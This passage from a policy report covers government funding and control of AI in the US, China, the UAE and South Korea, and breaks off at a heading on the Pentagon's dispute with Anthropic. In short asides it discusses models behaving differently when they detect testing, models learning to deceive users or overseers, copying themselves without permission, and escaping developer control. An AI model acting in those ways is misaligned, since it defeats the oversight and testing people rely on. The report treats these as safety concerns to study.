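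The pledge sets nothing aside for alignment. However, Nvidia has reserved the computing time in a separate five-year donation to Britain for research on the safety and security of AI agents. It values that donation at $250 million.

The National AI Research Resource is an older attempt to widen access to compute. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024, with other agencies and companies contributing computers, data and models. It is meant to help academics who can't afford such resources, whereas Genesis directs its resources towards problems the government has chosen. Nvidia's announcement of the $1 billion doesn't mention the older programme, so there is no reason to count the pledge as funding for it.

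### Congress and the 2027 budget

The order launching Genesis had no defined budget, as Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted at the time. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion to fund an AI and quantum office in the Department of Energy. This is probably the same $1.2 billion that Buntz described as a request for AI supercomputers.

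Both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee would instead cap spending on Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million, 39% of the White House's request. The draft isn't law, and the department could spend less than the cap.

As of 3 December 2026, Congress had not settled the matter, and a temporary law was keeping agencies at their 2026 funding levels until 11 December. None of the 12 annual spending bills for 2027 had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another temporary extension at current levels appeared inevitable. An extension would postpone any increase for Genesis, and failure to agree on one could disrupt the department's work.

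The next Congress may make the final decision on the 2027 budget. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants to wait until then so that her party has more influence. This may not hurt Genesis, which has support in both parties. Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on a House energy subcommittee, is enthusiastic about it but objects to what the administration has done to the rest of the Department of Energy's research.

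### Whether other research is paying for it

Ross complained that the administration had proposed a 7% cut to the Department of Energy's Office of Science, cancelled billions of dollars in grants and fired leading scientists, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the roughly $300 million that the department offered for Genesis projects in March 2026, but noted that the president was also proposing to cut the National Science Foundation by 55%. That would take the foundation from $8.8 billion in fiscal 2026 to $4.0 billion in 2027 (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

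Congress has so far blocked much of the administration's earlier science cuts. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that largely reversed them, according to El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026). The National Science Foundation's budget stayed at about $8.8 billion, so Genesis didn't grow at the expense of the foundation's overall budget that year.

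Other reports accuse Gil's office of diverting Department of Energy research money to Genesis. Gil disputed these reports in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. He has also repeatedly argued that Genesis is short of money and that Congress should provide more.

Some diversion of money is hard to avoid, though. Part of the $320 million came from existing appropriations, and a department with a fixed budget can't fund hundreds of new projects without spending less on something else. Critics would have a stronger case if they named the projects that lost funding and showed that these were more valuable than the AI work.

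### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

The order describes the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Gil compares it to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, according to El País.

Genesis has far less funding than the Manhattan Project, to which it has been compared. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, more than four times the $434 million in first-year Genesis grants even before adjusting for 80 years of inflation. In today's dollars, it cost more than $30 billion, at least six times the $5 billion that federal agencies say they have committed to Genesis.

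The two efforts also differ in who controls the technology. The Manhattan Project had one goal and one army general in charge. Companies ran many of its factories, but the government owned the factories and the bombs. Genesis has hundreds of goals and, unlike proposals for a government programme to build AGI, leaves private companies in control of general-purpose AI. Oak Ridge began as a Manhattan Project site, where the government owned the uranium enrichment equipment. Today the government owns the laboratory's supercomputer, but Google owns AlphaEvolve and could withdraw it.

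## China's government and its AI companies

Chinese companies build most of the country's leading AI models, as American companies do in the United States, but they work under much closer state control than their American rivals. The Chinese government can block their investors, discourage them from buying foreign chips and stop their top researchers from leaving the country. It has also begun to buy shares in DeepSeek, the best-known of these companies.

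The State Council, China's cabinet, set the overall direction in a 2017 plan for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the Council added a policy called "AI Plus", which is mostly about using AI rather than inventing it, and which calls for AI devices and agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the policy as an effort to spread AI through industry, services, government and science rather than confine it to a state weapons programme.

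Much of the government's help comes as compute. According to The Cairo Review, the agency that oversees China's largest state-owned companies has pushed them to invest more in compute, and the current five-year plan calls for the government to buy and lease computing services. Some cities give start-ups vouchers that cover part of their computing bills, which lets the cities support many companies without guessing which one will succeed. Several provinces have cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips.

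### From a city budget to a company

Guidance funds have to guess which companies to back. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces in detail the long route their money takes from public budgets to companies.

When a developer pays a Chinese city for the right to build on a plot of land, the money goes into the city's budget, and the city can put some of it into a guidance fund. A government agency usually manages the fund, chooses its investments and can veto deals. The other investors are often state-owned companies and state banks. Officials call these investors' money "social capital", although much of it also belongs to the state.

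Money that a city puts into a guidance fund probably won't go straight to a company. About 73% of what guidance funds invest goes into other funds first, and some of those invest in more funds. Eventually one of them buys shares in a company, which can spend the money on engineers or chips. If the company later lists on a stock exchange, part of the profit can return through the funds to the city.

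Many funds have to invest locally, or face pressure to do so. This spreads money to poorer provinces that private investors mostly ignore, but it can lead a city to back a mediocre local company over a better one elsewhere. Governments set up an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018. The number has fallen to about 115 a year since 2019, as the economy slowed and the rules became stricter.

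The national government also set up an AI industry fund in early 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. The fund can buy shares in companies directly, as it did with DeepSeek.

### Which companies got state money, and how they did

Beraja and colleagues combined two commercial databases of investment deals with China's company registration records. They followed the holdings of 1,863 government guidance funds through up to four layers of other funds and linked more than 90% of the money to companies that make goods or provide services. The funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. This was about 23% of everything they invested, only slightly more than the 21% that private venture funds put into AI.

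The study counts a company as an AI company if its registered description contains any of a list of keywords, including "big data", "robotics" and "automation". Under this broad definition, China has 1.4 million AI companies. Very few of them can be doing frontier AI research, so the $184 billion is a poor guide to how much state money has reached laboratories like DeepSeek.

The government funds chose companies that had produced less AI software. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had produced three times as much as government-backed ones. By the end of 2023, the government-backed companies had increased their output by around 500%, faster than the privately backed ones had.

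This is less impressive than it sounds, because the government-backed companies started from a low base. A company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by only 400% but adds more than twice as many products. The privately backed companies still produced more software in total. The study also can't show that state money caused the growth, since officials may have picked companies that were about to grow anyway, and the deal databases over-represent prominent and successful investments. The result is still evidence against the simplest criticism of guidance funds, that officials mostly waste the money or give it to friends.

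Private investors seem to follow government funds into AI companies. Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both government and private money, about 71% got the government money first. Private money was much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the government's money had come through another fund, and the effect was strongest for companies with little software of their own. Beraja and colleagues think investors treat the choice as a sign that a company fits the government's plans. If that's right, the state steers much more money than it spends. But they don't rule out that investors are paying for political connections, and they say it is unclear whether the gains justify the cost.

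### How DeepSeek was funded

DeepSeek, by contrast, became famous before it took state money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale. The company refused outside investment for years. It changed its mind in 2026 because it needed more compute and wanted to offer better staff benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*.

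DeepSeek has since raised money twice. The company hasn't published the details, so they come from unnamed sources and leaked documents. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* is the original report on the October round, and *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, repeats its figures. In the table, a dash means no figure was reported.

| Investor | June 2026 | October 2026 |
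|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20bn yuan | – |
| Tencent | 10bn yuan | 10bn yuan |
| CATL (a battery maker) and its chairman | 5bn yuan | 10bn yuan |
| National AI industry fund | 1bn yuan | 1bn yuan |
| Total raised | about 50bn yuan | 105.5bn yuan |
| Share from state investors | about 2% | about 27% |

The national AI fund at one point planned to lead DeepSeek's June funding round, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. It invested only about $150 million, but got better terms than the other outside investors. They had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, give up their votes and keep their stakes for five years. The state fund bought its shares directly and kept its voting rights, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* reports.

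Those votes can't have much influence. A Chinese luggage maker that had invested indirectly in DeepSeek disclosed a price that implied the company was worth about 351 billion yuan. At that price, 1 billion yuan buys less than 0.3% of DeepSeek, and Liang held nearly 90% before the June round.

State investors became much more important to DeepSeek in October, when China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-owned brokerages invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan each. They supplied 27% of the new money. In July DeepSeek was planning a smaller round at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan. If the valuation stayed near that level, the state investors bought roughly 5% or 6% of the company in October. It isn't clear whether they have voting rights.

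It is also unclear whether they were all acting on government orders. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026), CITIC Securities, one of the brokerages, is also preparing DeepSeek's planned stock-market listing. That gave it a commercial reason to take part.

### What the state has asked of DeepSeek

The state has also been a customer and a patron. By March 2025, local governments were building DeepSeek's models into their own systems and Liang was receiving invitations to meet China's leaders, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. Officials in Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent company is based, had also begun screening potential investors before they could meet the management.

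At about the same time, DeepSeek staff who worked on AI models had to hand in their passports. Outsiders could not confirm whether the company or the state had ordered this. By May 2026, government agencies were telling selected founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that they needed official approval to travel abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* says the agencies choose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and state-company executives in this way, but extending the practice to private companies is unusual.

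In September the restrictions grew to cover the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chipmaking, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and nobody has established how many people the rules affect. InternetUA also mentions a report that China's internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' questions to Claude, an American model.

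The government has been equally protective about ownership. The American company Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. The Chinese government demanded that Meta undo the purchase, barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during its investigation, and then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies. An AI founder in China can therefore no longer count on selling to an American buyer, even after moving the company abroad.

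### Chips and American export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by making slower versions for Chinese customers, including the H800, which the United States later restricted as well. DeepSeek used H800s to train the model that made it famous. The controls gave the Chinese government a strong argument for making China's own chips, since a company that relies on Nvidia can lose its supply whenever American policy changes.

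Beijing itself now seems to be limiting chip purchases. President Trump has said that it broadly refuses to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own" (quoted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*). Trump isn't a neutral source on this, but the claim fits Beijing's stated aim of self-reliance. Chinese firms already had 41% of China's AI chip market by May 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

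DeepSeek has helped with this effort. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, and the two companies have developed programming tools for the chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). But training a new model is harder than running a finished one. Officials reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips in 2025, but the attempt ran into technical problems and the company went back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek may still depend on Nvidia, since The Information's sources say it doubled its October fundraising partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips was rising.

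The export controls have probably increased the state's influence over Chinese AI companies. When good chips are scarce, a company has more reason to want state computing centres, cheap provincial electricity and a good relationship with Huawei. It also needs more money. DeepSeek had no outside investors until compute became too expensive, and then took money from several arms of the state within five months.

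### Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Alibaba depends much less on state money. It funds AI from its online shopping and cloud businesses, and in February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is more than twice what DeepSeek raised in its two rounds, and about six times the size of the national AI fund. Alibaba also designs its own AI chips, and it made more than a third of China's notable models of 2025.

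Alibaba's wealth doesn't protect it from the government. Soon after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators in 2020, regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Other executives presumably concluded that criticising the government in public is risky.

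The Shanghai AI Laboratory is closer to being a state developer of AI. It opened in 2020 with the city government's backing, trains general models and specialised ones for science, and releases many of them for anyone to use. It is a respectable laboratory but not the leading one, and it hasn't displaced the companies. Foreign developers who choose a Chinese model mostly choose one from Alibaba, DeepSeek or another company, and specialists know the laboratory better for its research on AI safety.

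### Whether the state leads Chinese AI

The Cairo Review argues that "state steering" describes China's approach to its AI companies better than "nationalization" does. Beijing has little need to own a company it can influence through licences, contracts, standards, data rules and access to compute. A takeover could also drive away the best engineers and slow the work, and the essay warns that even the present controls could do the same if they become heavier.

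DeepSeek's history mostly supports this view. Liang kept control, and the national fund settled for a tiny stake. He told investors that he put fundamental research and AGI ahead of short-term profit and would keep releasing open models. There is no sign that officials gave him that goal, and AI Plus has a different emphasis. The Cairo Review also says there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in the country's military industry. But American officials said in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military, though they haven't published proof.

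Sceptics can reply that the distinction between the state and a private company means little under one-party rule. Even if Liang controls DeepSeek's votes, the government can decide whether the company's researchers go abroad and whether a foreign company may buy it. Large private companies in China also have internal Communist Party committees. The Cairo Review concedes that Beijing could turn a private laboratory into a national asset "without changing the nameplate on the door".

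The sceptics are right that the government would win a serious dispute with a company. But most of its known interventions are prohibitions, such as those on leaving China, selling to Americans or buying certain chips. These limit what companies can do without determining what they research. The main exception is the push to train on Huawei chips, which DeepSeek apparently dropped when it didn't work. "State-led" is therefore a poor description of how Chinese companies do frontier AI research today, although private instructions from officials are the evidence outsiders would be least likely to see.

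### Model registration and safety research

China was early to make companies test their models before release. Since August 2023, companies that offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public have had to assess the service's safety and register it with the internet regulator if it could influence public opinion. Official guidance from 2024 tells companies to write at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them, and must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list of those it should refuse. Political content comes first among the 31 risks the guidance covers, which also include discrimination and inaccurate answers.

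These rules help alignment a little because they give companies practice in training a model to follow limits and measuring how often it does. A company can use the same methods to make its model avoid a banned political subject or refuse to help with a weapon.

The tests don't cover the harder problems, though. A model could give 2,000 acceptable answers and still behave badly as an agent with access to other computers, or it could give them only because it can tell that it is being tested. The rules also exempt models that a company hasn't offered to the public, so a laboratory could train and use a dangerous one internally without registering it. A company that trains its model to give evasive answers about Chinese politics is also teaching it to mislead users, which is close to the opposite of what most alignment researchers want.

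The rules have much less effect abroad, because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models, and anyone with the weights can retrain a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

China's safety bodies have less power than its internet regulator. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and government think tanks. It represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes, but it isn't a regulator. The new five-year plan may lead to something stronger, since The Cairo Review reports that it mentions model evaluation, national monitoring and managing AI risks over a system's whole life.

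Some of the published safety research is good. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including helping with biological weapons, deceiving the people in charge and copying themselves without permission. None of the models crossed the laboratory's "red lines", but developers have released much more capable ones since. DeepSeek also included safety tests in its paper on the R1 model in the journal *Nature*, and 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

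The state's growing stake in DeepSeek hasn't obviously helped safety. The reported terms of its two funding rounds cover votes, control and how long investors must stay invested, but not safety testing. The travel restrictions probably do some harm, because safety researchers in China and the West learn from each other partly by meeting, and a researcher who needs official permission for every conference will go to fewer.

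### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

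US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Each side would also be able to alert the other to a serious incident. These alerts could be the most useful part of the plan for alignment, because a model that escapes its developer's control in one country could easily attack computers in the other. But a week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). If "serious incident" is left undefined, a government can avoid embarrassment by deciding that what happened doesn't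 count as one.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent described the most specific result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

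China's account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). "Always involved" could also mean either that an officer studies each target or that one approves a hundred in a minute. Neither government has explained how the other could check that it was keeping the promise.

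There are reasons not to expect too much from these talks. The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the leaders also had tariffs, farm exports and oil shipping to discuss. Shortly before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on AI chip sales to China. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the same day as the meeting, Trump told other leaders at the summit that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

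The Cairo Review predicted before the September agreement that a dialogue would do more for crisis management than for arms control. It expected Washington to worry that safety cooperation would give away technology, and Beijing to worry that safety was an excuse to hold China back. The chip restrictions are unlikely to have eased Beijing's suspicion. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December, when they could at least agree on what counts as a serious incident.

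## National models in the United Arab Emirates and South Korea

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and South Korea are trying to catch up with the United States and China by developing national models, which are general AI models that a government builds or commissions to depend less on foreign suppliers. State bodies build the models in the UAE, while in South Korea companies build them and compete in a government contest for chips and data. Neither country had reached the frontier by early December 2026. South Korea's best model ranked tenth in the world on one index in August, and the government dropped the model's developer from the contest the same month.

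### The UAE's state builders

The government of Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest emirate, controls three of the four organisations that matter most and has close ties to the fourth, G42.

| Organisation | Who controls it | Role | Recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council | Builds the Falcon models | Falcon-Emirati, October 2026 |
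| Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI (MBZUAI) | Abu Dhabi state university | Builds the K2 models | K2 Horizon, September 2026 |
| G42 | Company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser; Microsoft owns a minority stake | Runs data centres and helps build models | K2 Think V2, January 2026 (with MBZUAI and the chip company Cerebras) |
| MGX | State investment company, also chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon | Buys shares in AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI | None |

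TII was once near the front of open-model development. Its Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, had 180 billion parameters and was one of the largest models anyone could download. The institute has since turned to small models. TII (2026) reports that Falcon H1R, with 7 billion parameters, scored 88.1% on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition. That put TII about a year behind OpenAI, whose o3-mini had scored 87.3% on the same test. The result is impressive for such a small model, but the problems had been public for almost two years, and scores on them are weak evidence of ability at other kinds of work.

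Falcon-Emirati is a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect of Arabic and isn't aimed at the frontier. The newspaper Al Bayan reports that it scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of the dialect's expressions, heritage and poetry, higher than any other open model tested.

MBZUAI is now the more ambitious builder. Its K2 Horizon family has six models. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, scored 31 in early September on the Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. In August, a Korean model had scored 47 and ranked below nine others. Unless the index changed in between, K2 Horizon was more than 16 points behind those nine.

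The university's own test results are more favorable. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports that the model scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using software tools. This beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and came close to another. The report also identifies expert-level science as the model's main weakness.

The gap in compute is much larger. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter in use for each token, or piece of text. K2 Horizon's largest model uses about 23.6 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on about 17 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 23.6 billion × 17 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^24, operations. Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, used all of its 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. The UAE therefore trained its best model in 2026 with about as much compute as Google had used for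 PaLM more than four years earlier. K2 Horizon is far more capable than PaLM because data and training methods have improved, but the leading companies have those improvements too, and much more compute.

K2 Horizon is unusually useful for alignment research because MBZUAI released the training data, the code and 380 intermediate versions along with the finished models. Eric Xing, who founded the institute behind it, told Reuters (*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026) that researchers could retrace its development. If a model learns to deceive its users, for example, they can look for the point in training when this began, which they can't do with Claude or GPT. The drawback, as with DeepSeek's open models, is that anyone can train the safeguards away.

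### What limits the UAE

The UAE's state-owned AI effort still depends on the US government, which has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to the country since 2023. G42 cut its ties with Chinese suppliers to win American trust. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That would be more than enough to train a much larger model than K2 Horizon, but G42 also supplies compute to others, including American companies.

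Talent is also scarce. The institute behind K2 Horizon has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi (MBZUAI, 2026), which suggests that it can't persuade enough specialists to move to the Gulf.

MGX gives Abu Dhabi another way to benefit from frontier AI. The fund makes money if OpenAI does well, whether or not K2 Horizon succeeds. But as a minority shareholder, MGX can't make OpenAI supply a customer against the US government's orders.

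### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry launched a contest in June 2025 to develop a national AI model. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the aim was a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. The ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. It gave them Nvidia chips and access to datasets, and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained.

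Judges marked each model out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for users' opinions. LG came first in January 2026. The ministry had planned to drop one team, but dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and then advertised for a replacement. Neither wanted to return, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). The start-up Motif Technologies took the place.

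Naver was eliminated in a dispute over what counts as building a model from scratch. According to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*, the ministry said that the company had fine-tuned foreign models, meaning that it had given finished models some extra training. The dispute was mostly about Naver's vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers a language model can use. Naver had taken the encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, and replied that the language model was its own work.

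The ministry's rule makes more sense as a way to give Korean engineers practice at every stage of training than as protection against being cut off, because Alibaba can't take back an encoder that Naver has already downloaded. The UAE has been more relaxed about building on foreign models. MBZUAI and G42 based the first K2 Think, released in September 2025, on a Qwen model. They switched to MBZUAI's own base model for the second version, which MBZUAI (2026) advertised as "fully sovereign". Three of the smaller K2 Horizon models still copy Qwen's layer sizes, though MBZUAI trained the weights itself.

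The second round, in August, was even more awkward for the ministry.

| Team | Model | Intelligence Index, August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that Motif 3 was the highest-ranked model from outside the United States and China. But the index was worth only 25 of the 100 points, according to *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (서, 2026). If the ministry converted the scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG earned it 4 points. Experts and users, whose assessments were worth 60 points, found Motif's model less practical than the others. The company objected and asked to see its detailed scores, but the same three teams remained in the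 contest (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

The ministry's scoring had some merit, though it was a strange way to look for a frontier model. A model that does well on tests may be hard to use, and judges also gave LG credit for reliability and risk management, which gives the teams at least some reason to work on safety.

### Distance from the frontier

Each remaining team was due to receive about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from about 768. One B200 can do roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Running at 40% of that speed, 1,000 of them would do about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in six months of training a single model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25. Six months on the government's chips alone therefore wouldn't match a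 training run from more than three years earlier, but the teams can add chips of their own to train larger models.

It is harder to tell from test scores how many months a model trails the frontier. On 2 December 2026, Artificial Analysis gave SK Telecom's A.X K2 a score of 9 and LG's K-EXAONE 8, compared with 66 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. A.X K2 itself hadn't got worse since August, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, so the scores from the two dates aren't comparable.

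LG has improved its model since the contest's second round. By LG's own measurements, K-EXAONE 2.5 beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by one or two points on three of four tests of AI agents. 이 (2026) points out in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다* that this is a modest achievement, because V4.1 Flash is a lightweight model and not DeepSeek's best.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, is more optimistic. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are due to launch free AI services for the public on 15 December, and Bae said the services had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign ones (ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026)). His claim doesn't quite contradict the index, because ordinary users ask easier questions than Artificial Analysis does and the companies can use foreign models for up to a fifth of the work. But nobody can check the figure without knowing which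 foreign services and tests the ministry used.

### From contest to state shareholding

The government has largely accepted that the contest is too small to reach the frontier. In October it announced a separate project, to start in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. That is ten times as many chips as each team has now, and the new chips are faster. Companies in the contest had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require a project on this scale.

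The ministry first considered giving the work to the contest's two winners. It decided against this because giving more than 10,000 chips to particular companies would look like favouritism, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. It now plans an open competition, and will buy shares instead of giving grants so that the public gets some of any profit. (India may also take a share in an AI company, Sarvam AI.) An opposition lawmaker put the project's full cost at 16 trillion won, about $12 billion, of which companies would supply 11 trillion won. OpenAI raised more than three times that total in a single funding round in 2025.

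As of 3 December, three teams were still in the original contest, and the ministry expected to choose two finalists in February 2027. They can join the frontier project or concentrate on models for particular industries. Parliament had just passed a budget that gives the ministry 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). This probably includes much of the money for the frontier project, but the article doesn't name the project.

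### Whether a national model is worth having

Security of supply is the best reason for a country to want a national model. In June 2026, foreign customers lost access to Claude Fable 5, one of the leading American models, after an order from the US government. A Korean hospital that had built its records system around the model could have lost it through no fault of its own. A national model protects against this if it is good enough for the job.

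A government can insure itself more cheaply by downloading an open Chinese or American model, which it can keep using even if the developer stops releasing new ones. It would need to test that model for security flaws, but the same is true of a Korean or Emirati one. A national model that runs on Nvidia chips also leaves the country dependent on American suppliers, although the country could keep running it for a while after an export ban, using the chips it already has.

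The argument from language is weaker than it sounds, because a country can close much of the gap in its own language by adapting an existing model. Developers of foreign models have less reason to care about Arabic dialects or Korean, and Arabic models have historically lagged behind English ones. However, *Jais 3* (2026) describes Arabic models made by giving the finished K2 Horizon models further training, which raised their average Arabic scores by 9 to 35 points. The same approach could work with a foreign open model. Building from scratch doesn't guarantee better results in the local language either, since K-EXAONE 2.0 scored below DeepSeek and Qwen on a test of expert knowledge in Korean.

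Bae also warns that the gap in power between countries with frontier AI and those without could become much wider. A country that can build its own models should be able to bargain for better terms from foreign suppliers. This may be true at the frontier, but a model years behind in compute is unlikely to give a country much leverage over OpenAI. South Korea already has better leverage in Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need.

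Attracting customers is a further problem. KT, a Korean telecoms company, processed 500 billion tokens in a month on OpenRouter, an international marketplace for AI models (Kim, 2026, *KT Processes 500 Billion AI Tokens on OpenRouter*). Only three of KT's seven models on the marketplace were Korean, and the total doesn't show how much of the demand was for those three. In South Korea, the ministry requires Korean models to do at least 80% of the work in its free public services, a rule it wouldn't need if they were the obvious choice.

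Running two programmes makes the spending harder to defend. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, says that companies and public bodies would simply use the frontier model if it succeeded. Bae answers that a factory often needs something cheap, fast and specialised rather than the most capable model. He's probably right, but a factory could adapt an existing open model.

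The contest's most lasting benefit may be the people it trains, as it was for Japan's Fifth Generation project. Korean engineers who have trained a large model from scratch will be more useful to the frontier project than another set of benchmark scores. But Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to say what the new project is for and how long it will take, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He has reason to ask, since the original contest's target was 95% of a standard that kept moving, and the government announced a second, much larger project before it had picked the winners of the first.

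## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

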